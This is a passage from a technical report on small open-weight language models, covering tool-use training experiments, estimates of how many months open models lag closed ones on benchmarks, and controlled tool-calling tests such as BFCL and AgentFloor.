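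## Training experiments on tool use

A model that has learned to use tools can look up facts it lacks and run a program for arithmetic it does poorly. Tool use involves several skills, and a model may have some of them without the others. Suppose a user asks for the population of the city where the inventor of the ballpoint pen was born. The model has to decide whether it needs a tool, since any figure stored in its weights may be out of date. It has to choose the search tool over the calculator and fill in a query as the argument. It then has to use the results by finding the birthplace (Budapest) and putting it in a second query. If a search fails, it has to recover by trying another. Once it has the figure, it has to stop and answer.

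Most experiments report only whether the final answer was right, which combines all these skills in one score. Researchers who measured the skills separately have found that a change can affect one without affecting others. In the quantisation tests described earlier, for example, 4-bit weights made one model choose the wrong tool more often but did not affect how well it recovered.

### Learning from examples of calls

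Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues showed in *Toolformer* (2023) that a model could produce its own training examples. A 6.7-billion-parameter model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and the software executed them. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict, then fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls. The model learned when a call was useful, but it could not feed the result of one call into another. *ToolLLM* (2023) addressed this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on sequences of calls, drawn from more than 16,000 real web services. ChatGPT wrote the tasks and searched for sequences that solved them. Both models are long out of date, but their successors use the same basic ideas.

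Developers now generate most training data for tool calls with a strong model and then filter it. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) used three filters. A program checked the format of each call, the software ran it, and a language model judged whether the result answered the request. Running the call catches misspelled arguments and crashes, but a weather request for the wrong city runs without error, so the language model has to catch such mistakes and will miss some.

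Training on single calls teaches a model to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. To learn the other skills, it needs trajectories, which are complete records of a task, including the reasoning, calls, results and final answer. Training on a trajectory works like the distillation described in the previous section, except that the tool's results stay in the context and the loss covers only the tokens the model would write itself. A successful trajectory may still contain a bad call, and a student trained on all of it would learn to make that call too.

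### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a call but, as noted earlier, not its content. It can also hide an error that the harness would otherwise have caught. After blocking the tokens that would break the tool's declared format, or schema, the software rescales the probabilities that remain:

*p*′(*a*) = *p*(*a*) / (sum of *p* over all allowed tokens)

Suppose a reminder tool accepts the priorities "low", "normal" and "high", each of which is one token, and a user says that a task is urgent. The model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "urgent", 0.25 to "normal", 0.10 to "high" and 0.05 to "low". Constrained decoding blocks "urgent" because the tool does not accept it, and the probabilities become 0.625 for "normal", 0.25 for "high" and 0.125 for "low". The most likely call now sets the priority to "normal", which is wrong but valid, so the harness accepts it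 without reporting an error. Without the constraint, the harness would have rejected "urgent" with an error message, and the model might then have chosen "high".

Sharma and Mehta therefore recommend separately measuring the share of calls that can run and the share whose arguments are exactly right. They also claim that small models with enforced schemas often match or beat much larger ones at calling functions. Their table of reliability figures is not evidence for this, because they describe its values as "representative" and tell readers to fill in their own measurements.

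### Learning to search by trial and error

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts to use a tool. With a search tool, for example, the model writes a query, a retrieval system adds the most relevant passages to the text, and the model searches again or answers. As in RLVR on mathematics, a program checks only the final answer, so the reward for that answer is also used to train the queries. The retrieved passages are excluded from the loss because the model would otherwise learn to reproduce Wikipedia text.

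Most published results with this method come from models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Earlier researchers found it too unstable at 0.5 to 1 billion parameters unless the small model also learned from a larger teacher. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tried it without a teacher on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each query returned five passages, and each attempt could last up to ten turns and 8,192 tokens. They trained the model on about 20,000 questions from MuSiQue, whose questions each link two to four facts, and tested it on 51,713 questions from seven sets, six of which it had not trained on.

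They compared three rewards:

- **Exact match** gives 1 if the answer is the same as the reference, word for word, and 0 otherwise.
- **Word overlap** gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the answer.
- **Word overlap with a floor** also gives 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format.

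If the reference is "University of Vienna" and the model answers "Vienna University", exact match gives a score of 0, while word overlap gives 2 × 1 × ⅔ / (1 + ⅔) = 0.8. Jayadas and colleagues trained on groups of five attempts, comparing each attempt with the others in its group. If the other four attempts are completely wrong, exact match gives all five the same reward and the model learns nothing. With word overlap, the mean reward is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the nearly correct attempt gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5.

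The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers across the seven test sets. Each reward had three runs that differed only in random seed. The figures are for the best version of the model in the first 180 training steps. The untrained model scored 9.2.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Word overlap | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
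| Word overlap with a floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |

Every run roughly tripled the score, so a model this small can learn to search better. The best run, which used word overlap and continued to step 310, reached 35.2 and was still improving. One full run cost about $120 to $140 in rented computing. The starting score was a fair baseline because the researchers had already improved the prompt. A shorter message raised the untrained model's score 6.6-fold, and choosing the best of 12 wordings raised it about 1.7-fold again. The gain from training would have looked far larger against the original prompt.

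The evidence against exact match is weaker. It came last for all three seeds, but if the rewards made no difference, one of the three rewards would still come last every time in one case out of nine. The chance falls to one in 27 for a reward named in advance. Jayadas and colleagues argue that exact match qualifies, although they had not registered the prediction. They also picked each run's best version using the same test questions they report scores on, which inflates all the scores. Only the 6.9-point gap between exact match and word overlap for seed 44 is clearly larger than this inflation, and it shrank to 3.4 points when those runs continued to step 310, so training with exact match may just be slower.

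### Much of the gain came from learning to stop

At the start of training, 62 to 68 per cent of attempts reached the token limit, and 72 to 75 per cent ended without a valid answer. By the end, only about 1 per cent of attempts reached the limit with either of the word-overlap rewards. With the exact-match reward, the share was still 9.7, 14.1 and 35.6 per cent for the three seeds.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the improvement on the training questions came from producing an answer more often. At first, about 4.6 per cent of attempts were exactly right, but only about 27 per cent produced an answer, so around one answer in six was correct. The longest word-overlap run peaked at 21.9 per cent exactly right and ended with nearly every attempt producing an answer, so by then about one answer in five was correct. The calculation probably understates what the model learned about searching,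 because the questions it finished at the start were presumably the easier ones.

The test results also suggest that the models trained with different rewards perform differently mostly because some finish more often than others. On questions that needed several facts, the models trained with exact match failed to finish 22.8 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent for word overlap and 5.0 per cent with the floor. But among attempts that finished after exactly two searches, the exact-match models were right slightly more often (38.6 per cent) than the word-overlap models (37.8) or those with the floor (34.1). These groups contain different questions, so the small differences between them mean little. Under exact match, a wrong answer earns the same reward as no answer, so finishing rarely increases a weak model's reward.

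Training also led the model to use fewer searches and tokens. In the longest word-overlap run, searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4, and tokens fell from 6,435 to 3,694. Jayadas and colleagues think the token limit caused this by acting as a penalty on length, although they did not test other limits. The reduction matters on a local machine because every extra passage takes up cache.

None of the rewards fixed the use of search results. In the attempts that Jayadas and colleagues inspected, the most common remaining mistake was failing to identify the linking fact, such as Budapest in the example above. Even the best run answered only 16.1 per cent of the MuSiQue test questions correctly, against 53.1 per cent on TriviaQA, where one search is usually enough.

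Jayadas and colleagues also ran the same tests on a larger model from *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the best-known version of this method. That model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B, scored 19.9 before training and 34.1 after. Qwen3.5-0.8B finished about a point higher after training on roughly 1/26 as many prompts. However, it belongs to a newer generation, read five passages per search instead of three, and had different training questions and a different reward. Jayadas and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a result. Alibaba also hasn't documented how it made Qwen3.5-0.8B, so some of the model's ability may come from a larger teacher model used at an earlier stage.

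Experiments on larger models differ on which reward works better. In one at 7 billion parameters, word overlap also worked better. In another, at 3 billion and above, exact match worked better because models rewarded for overlap stopped giving answers until the researchers added a penalty. Jayadas and colleagues did not see this collapse, even without the floor, and nobody has yet explained when it happens.

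### How Meta trained Muse Glimmer

The experiments described so far used one tool and short tasks. Muse Glimmer, the 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026, is an example of how a large company trains a small model for general agent work. Its teacher was Muse Spark, a much larger closed model from Meta. Meta's announcement, reproduced by IT-Online, describes three training phases, and the company's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), gives the details.

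**Pretraining.** During Muse Spark's pretraining, Meta recorded its scores for the 256 most likely next tokens at each position. Muse Glimmer was trained to match these scores by minimising KL divergence (explained in the previous section). The vocabulary has 202,048 tokens, so the recorded scores leave out more than 99.8 per cent of the options at each position. Nearly all of the omitted tokens are very improbable, but ignoring them makes Muse Glimmer's probabilities slightly wrong. Meta therefore switched to ordinary next-token prediction on real text for the last 5 per cent of this phase.

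In mid-training, Meta next trained the model on worked solutions and specialist material. It then extended the model's context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and added agent trajectories. Meta did not use the teacher's probabilities for this step because it considered them less reliable on long agent tasks.

In post-training, Meta fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning, coding and tool use, then combined on-policy distillation from Muse Spark with reinforcement learning. Some of the examples were attempts from Muse Spark's own reinforcement learning. Meta kept those that earned a high enough reward, preferred those from later in training, and removed any that revealed the teacher's name.

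To produce simulated data for tool use, Meta's software created fictional people, each with 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of emails, calendar entries, documents and messages. An agent then carried out tasks for them with imitation tools that took the same arguments as the real ones and returned results in the same format. When the agent messaged a contact, a language model wrote the reply. Each task had criteria for judging the outcome, and some tasks lasted several simulated days.

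Meta then discarded any trajectory in which the agent failed, invented information or falsely claimed success. If a successful trajectory contained a bad tool call, Meta kept the trajectory but left the bad call out of the loss. The student can then learn the correction that follows, with the error in its context, without learning to make the error. This is more precise than a single reward for the outcome, which would reinforce the bad call.

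It is hard to tell how much each phase contributed. *Muse Glimmer 30B* states that on-policy distillation consistently improved the later reinforcement learning and worked better than reinforcement learning alone for a model of this size, but it gives no figures alongside either claim. Its main comparison is with Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 models, which differ from Muse Glimmer in almost every respect, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training.

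Some of the trained behaviour also depends on the user's software. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the guide to the compressed model, explains that the model uses different markers for the end of a message and the end of its turn. Software that stops at the wrong marker cuts off the second of two simultaneous tool calls. The guide also warns that the model produces no answer when it runs out of context, and an automatic test records this as a wrong answer.

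Meta could carry out the first phase only because it owned the closed teacher model, so few other developers could copy it. Anyone can now download and modify Muse Glimmer, but only Meta decides whether to use a stronger Muse Spark to train a successor.

### Can tools replace stored knowledge?

A search tool might supply facts that a small model lacks, and a program might do its calculations. Testing this requires running the same model with and without the tool. In the experiment by Jayadas and colleagues, even the untrained model could search, so the 26-point gain shows the value of learning to search, not the value of search itself.

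*Search-R1* includes such a comparison for Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on the same seven test sets.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.4 | 27.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.4 | 32.5 |

When the untrained model was given search, the software looked up the question once and passed the results to the model. The trained model wrote its own queries and could search several times. Search and training together added 19.1 points. Search contributed 13.6 of those points if it is added before training and 10.1 if it is added after, so about half to seven tenths of the gain comes from the retrieval system and the text it supplies. Training helped even without search, perhaps partly because the model learned to give short answers that match the reference exactly.

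When Jayadas and colleagues had the untrained 3-billion-parameter model run its own searches, it scored 19.9, about 7 points lower than when it was given the passages automatically. For simple questions, an owner might therefore get better results by having the software search every time than by relying on a small model to decide whether to search.

Most of the words in the small agent's answers also appeared in the passages it had retrieved (83.0 and 88.5 per cent in two of the runs), which is another sign of how much the retrieval system contributes. The model may have known some of these answers already, so these figures are an upper limit on what it copied. Even with Wikipedia available, the model was unreliable, and its best run got nearly two thirds of the test questions wrong by the strict standard of exact match.

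Running a program can do a model's calculations for it, but cannot supply a fact such as a birthplace. Schick and colleagues tested the benefit for calculation by blocking their model's tool calls. On ASDiv, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the model solved about 15 per cent without its calculator and 40 per cent with it. GPT-3, more than 25 times its size, solved 14 per cent. Schick's model still had to work out which sum to give the calculator. If its programs were correct, the Qwen2.5-Math model described earlier, which wrote Python programs and made up their output, would similarly benefit from a code interpreter.

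Tools make up for some missing knowledge, mainly when a searchable source contains the fact and the model can write a suitable query. Sharma and Mehta, who favour small models for most agent work, still recommend a frontier model for questions that retrieval cannot answer and for combining many sources on an open subject. A model with little knowledge of a subject may also fail to detect that its first answer needs checking, and none of these experiments measured that ability separately.

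The stored knowledge also takes up memory. The exact Wikipedia index that other researchers use needed about 65 GB, so Jayadas and colleagues used a compressed one of about 16 GB, which found nearly as many of the right passages. That is more than the 13.5 GB a 27-billion-parameter model needs at 4 bits, although the index can sit in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card. An owner who uses a commercial search service doesn't have to store an index, but the company running the service can see every query and refuse to answer it.

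## Measuring the gap in months from benchmark scores

Analysts usually express the gap between open and closed models as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a benchmark score and an open model reaching the same score. The lag gives a rough idea of how soon people can run on their own machines what was once available only from a company's servers. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about 3 months to about a year. Much of the spread comes from whether analysts count open models of any size or only small ones, and from how strictly they define "the same score".

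### The threshold method

The simplest way to measure a lag is to pick a score and look up two dates:

lag = (date the first open model reaches the score) − (date the first closed model reaches it)

Epoch AI published a table in August 2025 that lists small open-weight models separately, so we can use it to calculate their lag. OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, on 5 December 2024. The first small model in the table to reach 52 was Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which scored 53 on 29 July 2025. The lag is 236 days, or almost eight months.

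An analyst can also start from the open model's score. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, takes each record-breaking open model and finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. The Qwen model scored 53, one point above o1, so its earliest match is o3-mini at its high setting, which scored 55 on 30 January 2025. This shortens the lag by almost two months, to 180 days.

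Lags jump like this because the best closed score rises in steps. In the table, it went from 43 to 52 when o1 appeared, so the method matches every open score from 44 to 52 with o1. QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba model, scored 48 in March 2025, so its lag was only 91 days.

On the other three measures, no small model had matched o1 by 5 August 2025, the date of the last small model in the table. The best small-model scores were 74 against o1's 75 on GPQA Diamond, 82 against 84 on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and 1,382 against 1,398 on LMArena, where users choose between two models' answers. These lags had reached 243 days and were still growing. Averaging only the lags that have ended leaves these cases out and makes open models look closer than they are.

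### Models for one consumer card in August 2025

To address both problems, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's record scores over time and measured the average distance between the lines. Models that fit on one top consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LMArena. Epoch AI summarised this as a lag of 6 to 12 months. The lines smooth out sudden jumps, so the average lag on GPQA Diamond could be 7.4 months even though small models had gone eight months without matching o1.

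The four results are not independent, since the Artificial Analysis index includes GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI also warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LMArena fits this warning because LMArena has no fixed set of answers to train towards, but it could have other causes, since users' votes also reflect tone and formatting.

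In LMArena's ratings, the best small model was 79 points behind GPT-5, the top-rated closed model in the table. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated model's expected share of votes is 1 / (1 + 10^(−79/400)), or 61 per cent. Users would therefore prefer the small model's answer in about two comparisons out of five, even though it was a year behind by Epoch AI's measure.

The scores may overstate the performance an owner gets. Epoch AI counted a model as runnable if its 4-bit version fitted on the card, but took the scores from public evaluations and developers' reports, which presumably used versions with more bits. The quantisation studies described earlier suggest that 4-bit versions perform only slightly worse on short questions, but lose more on agent tasks.

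### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

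expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The slope *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and one model is 8 points more capable than another. If the weaker model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the two should score 50 and 69 per cent. On a benchmark 30 points easier, their scores should be much closer, at 95 and 98 per cent.

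Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large collection of scores. It can therefore compare two models scored on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

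The index reduces each model to one number, so it works best when models that are good at one kind of task are also good at others. Two models with the same ECI may have quite different strengths.

### An estimate for small models in 2026

Any later estimate of the consumer-card lag must use scores from a single version of an index. Artificial Analysis has changed its tests several times, so its scores from different years are not comparable. Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 scored 53 on the version used in August 2025. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed frontier model, also scored 53 on the version used in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Comparing these scores directly would wrongly put a 2025 model for a home computer level with a frontier model a year later.

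Every score in Epoch AI's September 2026 table comes from the same version of the ECI, which avoids this problem. The table below applies the threshold method to those scores, starting from each open model's score. It includes each open-weight model since 2024 that fits on one card and set a record for its size class, excluding developer-hosted versions.

| Released | Small model | ECI | First closed model at or above this score | Lag in days |
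|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Phi-3-small | 121.6 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 406 |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 122.4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 468 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 91 |
| June 2025 | Magistral Small | 134.2 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 271 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20B | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 231 |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 | 471 |
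| April 2026 | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 145.0 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 363 |

The best small model of April 2026 was therefore about a year behind the frontier. The difference in points supports this. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 13.5 points less than GPT-5.4 Pro, the leading closed model when Qwen was released. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so a gap of that size corresponds to 11.6 months.

The uncertainty in these lags is large. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the Qwen model's score runs from 142.1 to 148.1. The lag is 483 days at the low end and 250 days at the high end, even if the closed models' scores are exact. Small chance differences in score can also change the lag by months. With another 0.3 points, Gemma 4 31B would have been matched with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of o1, and its lag would have been 367 days instead of 471.

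The table doesn't reliably show whether small models are catching up or falling behind. It omits several of the strongest ones from 2025, including Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, so the apparent increase between August 2025 and April 2026 may come from the missing entries.

This method cannot establish the lag for late 2026, because Epoch AI's table has no score for Muse Glimmer or Qwen3.8-27B, and Inkling 2 Mini came out afterwards. If none of these models improved on Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, small models were 16 months behind the frontier on 1 September 2026. They probably did improve on it, so the lag was probably shorter.

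A more recent Mozilla report, covered by Tom's Hardware, measures the gap in points. In data up to 1 September 2026, the best open model that fits on one graphics processor (GPU) scored 40, which was 23 points below the top score. The best one that fits on a single server was 10 points below. "One GPU" may not mean a consumer card, because the article doesn't name the processor and elsewhere mentions a model that needs at least 180 GB and fits on one data-centre chip. The gap can't be converted into months from the article alone, because it doesn't say when a closed model first scored 40. The figures support the main conclusion that the gap is much wider when the comparison is restricted to smaller hardware.

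### Open-weight models of any size

Most published estimates of the lag cover open-weight models of any size, and they are much shorter than estimates limited to small models. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average difference in scores was 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap had varied a great deal, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had briefly closed it in 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of 4 months since the start of that year and an average difference of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. The difference between the two average lags is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate.

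These two results from May seem inconsistent. The frontier rises about 15 points a year, so it takes 6.4 months to rise 8 points, rather than 4 months. The main reason for the difference is that Epoch AI counts a statistical tie as catching up. It resamples the benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open model scores higher than an earlier closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch AI treats the two as level. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be 6 months, which is close to the 6.4 months calculated from the points gap.

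Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the rule. It was released on 20 April 2026 and has an ECI of 151.6 in the May data. The frontier had passed that score 153 days earlier with Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5. But the intervals are about 10 points wide, so the recalculations may not clearly separate the two models. In that case, the lag is measured from the next closed model that is clearly better. If that was GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, the lag would be only 74 days.

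Counting ties gives the shortest lag consistent with the data, while the stricter rule gives a better estimate of the likely lag. The 363-day lag for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B is based on the stricter rule, so the comparable figure is 6 months. On this index, limiting the comparison to models that fit on one card roughly doubled the lag in early 2026.

Other analysts have reached similar figures for models of any size with different data:

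- Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, using the length of task that models can complete, Tom's Hardware reports.
- Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* judged in July 2026 that a gap previously debated at 6 to 9 months had shrunk to perhaps 3 to 5.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

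This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the same model can have very different lags on different indices. On version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb matched GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open model released in June 2026, with GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. In Epoch AI's September table, GLM-5.2 scored 4.5 points below GPT-5.4, and the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score was Gemini 3 Pro, released 6.9 months before it. Both comparisons used the same rule, so the choice of index alone roughly doubled the lag.

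Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think no fixed set of benchmarks can cover several years, since each set suits the models of its time. For *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they divided the history of language models into three eras, chose about four benchmarks for each, and ran most of the tests themselves. In the reasoning era, an open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current agent era, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2.

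Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. That is a lot to infer from three eras, and the result depends on which closed model they measure from. Measured from Claude Opus 4.5, the catch-up time is 56 per cent of the previous era's, but it is 71 per cent if measured from GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their own tests. Their approach does help explain why the lag moves in cycles, with closed laboratories pulling ahead after a new idea and open developers catching up once they work out how to copy it.

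Extending a trend line is even riskier. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026 and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. The post presented this partly as a joke and also checked 18 separate benchmarks. On 3 December, Raschka still found a lag of three months.

### Private tests show a longer lag

Developers can train models on a public benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident, or on similar tasks. They have much less opportunity to do so with private benchmarks, whose organisers keep the questions secret. A 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks found that open models of any size were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

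The analysts set thresholds every 5 percentage points on most benchmarks and recorded when the first closed model and the first open model crossed each one. For example, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview, and each crossing counted as one measurement. The analysts excluded cases where an important model was missing and might have crossed first, which left about 110 measurements. On both kinds of benchmark, the open models' lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

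They dated each lag to the release of the open model, so their result shows how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones. It doesn't predict how long open models will take to match today's closed models, which nobody can know until it happens.

One bias in the method, which the analysts call a winner's curse, exaggerates the lag. The first model to cross a threshold has often been lucky, and a group with more models has more chances to be lucky. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent, ten closed models and three open ones all have a true score of 48, and chance moves each result by a standard deviation of 2 points. The probability that at least one model reaches the threshold is 82 per cent for the closed group and 40 per cent for the open group, so the closed group would probably cross first even though the models are equally good. Since benchmark organisers usually test more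 closed models, this could lengthen the measured lags.

The private figure may be too high for two other reasons. Organisers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and errors in the hosting software can lower these models' scores. Some private benchmarks are also not entirely private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, which may have helped closed models. The public figures have a different weakness, since many of the older scores come from the models' developers.

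These problems could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The winner's curse also applies to public benchmarks, so it can't easily explain why the lag on private ones is nearly twice as long. Epoch AI also says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because they are optimised more heavily for public ones. The analysts suspect that the lag on real work is longer than on either kind of test, because closed laboratories have more varied data and more customer feedback, though they describe this as speculation.

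None of these analyses separates private from public tests for small models. If small models' lag were also four months longer on private tests, it would grow from about a year to around 16 months. If it again almost doubled, it would approach two years. Some increase is plausible because Epoch AI warns that small models are especially likely to be optimised for benchmarks. But the ECI already includes some private tests, so these estimates may count part of the effect twice.

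### What a lag in months leaves out

Every lag described here is measured from a closed model's public release, not from the end of its training. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate a delay of 114 days for a more recent Anthropic model, assuming its training ended in mid-February 2026. The release date is the right starting point for comparing what people can use. Measuring how far open models trail the best systems inside the laboratories requires adding these delays and subtracting the shorter time that open developers spend between training and release. The data omit closed models that their developers never release.

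Release dates for open-weight models can be misleading too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its weights on 27 July. The model was 133 days behind on the ECI when it was announced, and anyone who wanted to run it without Moonshot's servers would have to wait another 11 days.

An average lag also hides differences between skills. The smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had overtaken GPT-4o in mathematics but still trailed it in science, so a single lag would not have fit either subject. Among models of all sizes, open ones are 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which is more than the general figure. The writer of Interconnects, who works on the open Olmo models, advises against averaging across tests for this reason. He expects open models to stay closest to closed ones in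 coding, where public code is plentiful and programs can check the results.

People's preferences may not follow average scores either. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combination of tests, yet their firm still prefers Fable for daily work. They say this is because Anthropic has built better software around its model and because benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for real work.

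Models with similar scores can also cost very different amounts to run. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on one terminal-work benchmark, at less than a fifth of the cost per test. Those prices are for using both models through someone else's servers. An organisation running Kimi K3 on its own hardware would need to store about 1.56 TB of files and, according to the makers of vLLM, use at least eight of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

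The main drawback of matching a score with a small model is the extra time it takes. Reasoning models can reach a high score by writing much longer answers, and Epoch AI found that their average output was growing fivefold each year. A benchmark that records only whether the answer is right gives the same score to a correct answer of 2,000 tokens and one of 20,000, although the longer answer takes a local machine at least ten times as long.

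## Controlled tests of tool use against an API model

Organisations often use different prompts and software to produce their published benchmark scores, so part of the gap between two models may come from how each was tested. A controlled test gives every model the same tasks, tools and harness. Few such tests compare small open-weight models with API-only ones on tool use, and their results vary widely. A 26-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5 on short tasks with simple tools, but models of similar size completed far fewer tasks than newer API models did on real office software.

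### What the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard measures

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely used test of tool calls. In its basic form, a model reads a request and the descriptions of some functions, then writes a call. "Simple" questions offer one function, and "multiple" questions offer several, of which one is right. "Parallel" questions need several calls at once. Other questions offer only irrelevant functions, and the model should call none of them. Experts wrote the "non-live" questions, and users contributed the "live" ones.

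The software checks most calls without running them. It breaks each call into a syntax tree (the function's name, its arguments and their values) and compares this with the correct call. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the arguments can be in any order but must have the correct types, so a call that gives the number 5 as the text "5" fails.

This is a good test of whether a model can choose a tool and fill in its arguments. But a single-call question ends before the tool returns anything, so the score doesn't measure whether the model can use a result, recover from an error or stop at the right time. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of calls. Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single calls but had trouble with memory and long tasks. The leaderboard has since grown to cover these skills, and its fourth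 version tests web search and memory, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. Two BFCL scores can therefore be compared only if they come from the same version and the same categories.

### AgentFloor

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tests how complex a task small models can handle, using 30 tasks in six tiers of increasing difficulty. The first tier needs no tools. The second needs one call, and the third needs two, with the first call's result used in the next. In the fourth tier, the right next step depends on an earlier result. The fifth requires the model to combine several sources and deal with conflicts between them. The sixth requires it to plan over 8 to 12 calls while keeping to a set of constraints.

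All the tasks use the same eight tools, which search for records, look one up, read an attribute, list options, check a constraint, compare records, compute a value and submit a decision. The tools run on a small in-memory database. The same call always returns the same result, and no outside service can fail or change during the test.

Karmakar and Chatterjee ran 16 open-weight models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters through Ollama, a program for running models locally. They wrote five versions of each prompt and gave each version to each model five times, so each model had 125 runs per tier. GPT-5 was the only API model they sampled fully, with three versions of each prompt and three attempts at each version, or 45 runs per tier (49 in the highest). Follow-up experiments brought the total to 16,542 runs.

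A run passes only if the model gives the correct final answer, makes the required calls and does nothing forbidden, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. This is stricter than the benchmark in Jang and colleagues' quantisation study, where a model could recover from several bad calls. The harness also accepts only native tool calls, which use the format each developer trained into its model, and ignores correct calls written as ordinary text.

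The table compares GPT-5 with Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model that had the highest overall score among the open models. Scores are percentages of runs passed, and differences are in percentage points.

| Tier | Step limit | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1 | 100.0 | 80.0 | +20.0 | +8.9 to +33.3 |
| One call | 2 | 100.0 | 97.8 | +2.2 | 0.0 to +6.7 |
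| Chain of two calls | 4 | 73.3 | 82.2 | −8.9 | −24.4 to +6.7 |
| Branching | 6 | 53.3 | 51.1 | +2.2 | −13.3 to +17.8 |
| Combining sources | 8 | 40.0 | 42.2 | −2.2 | −20.0 to +15.6 |
| Long planning | 10 | 0.0 | 10.2 | −10.2 | −18.4 to −2.0 |
| All tasks | | 60.0 | 59.6 | +0.4 | −5.1 to +5.8 |

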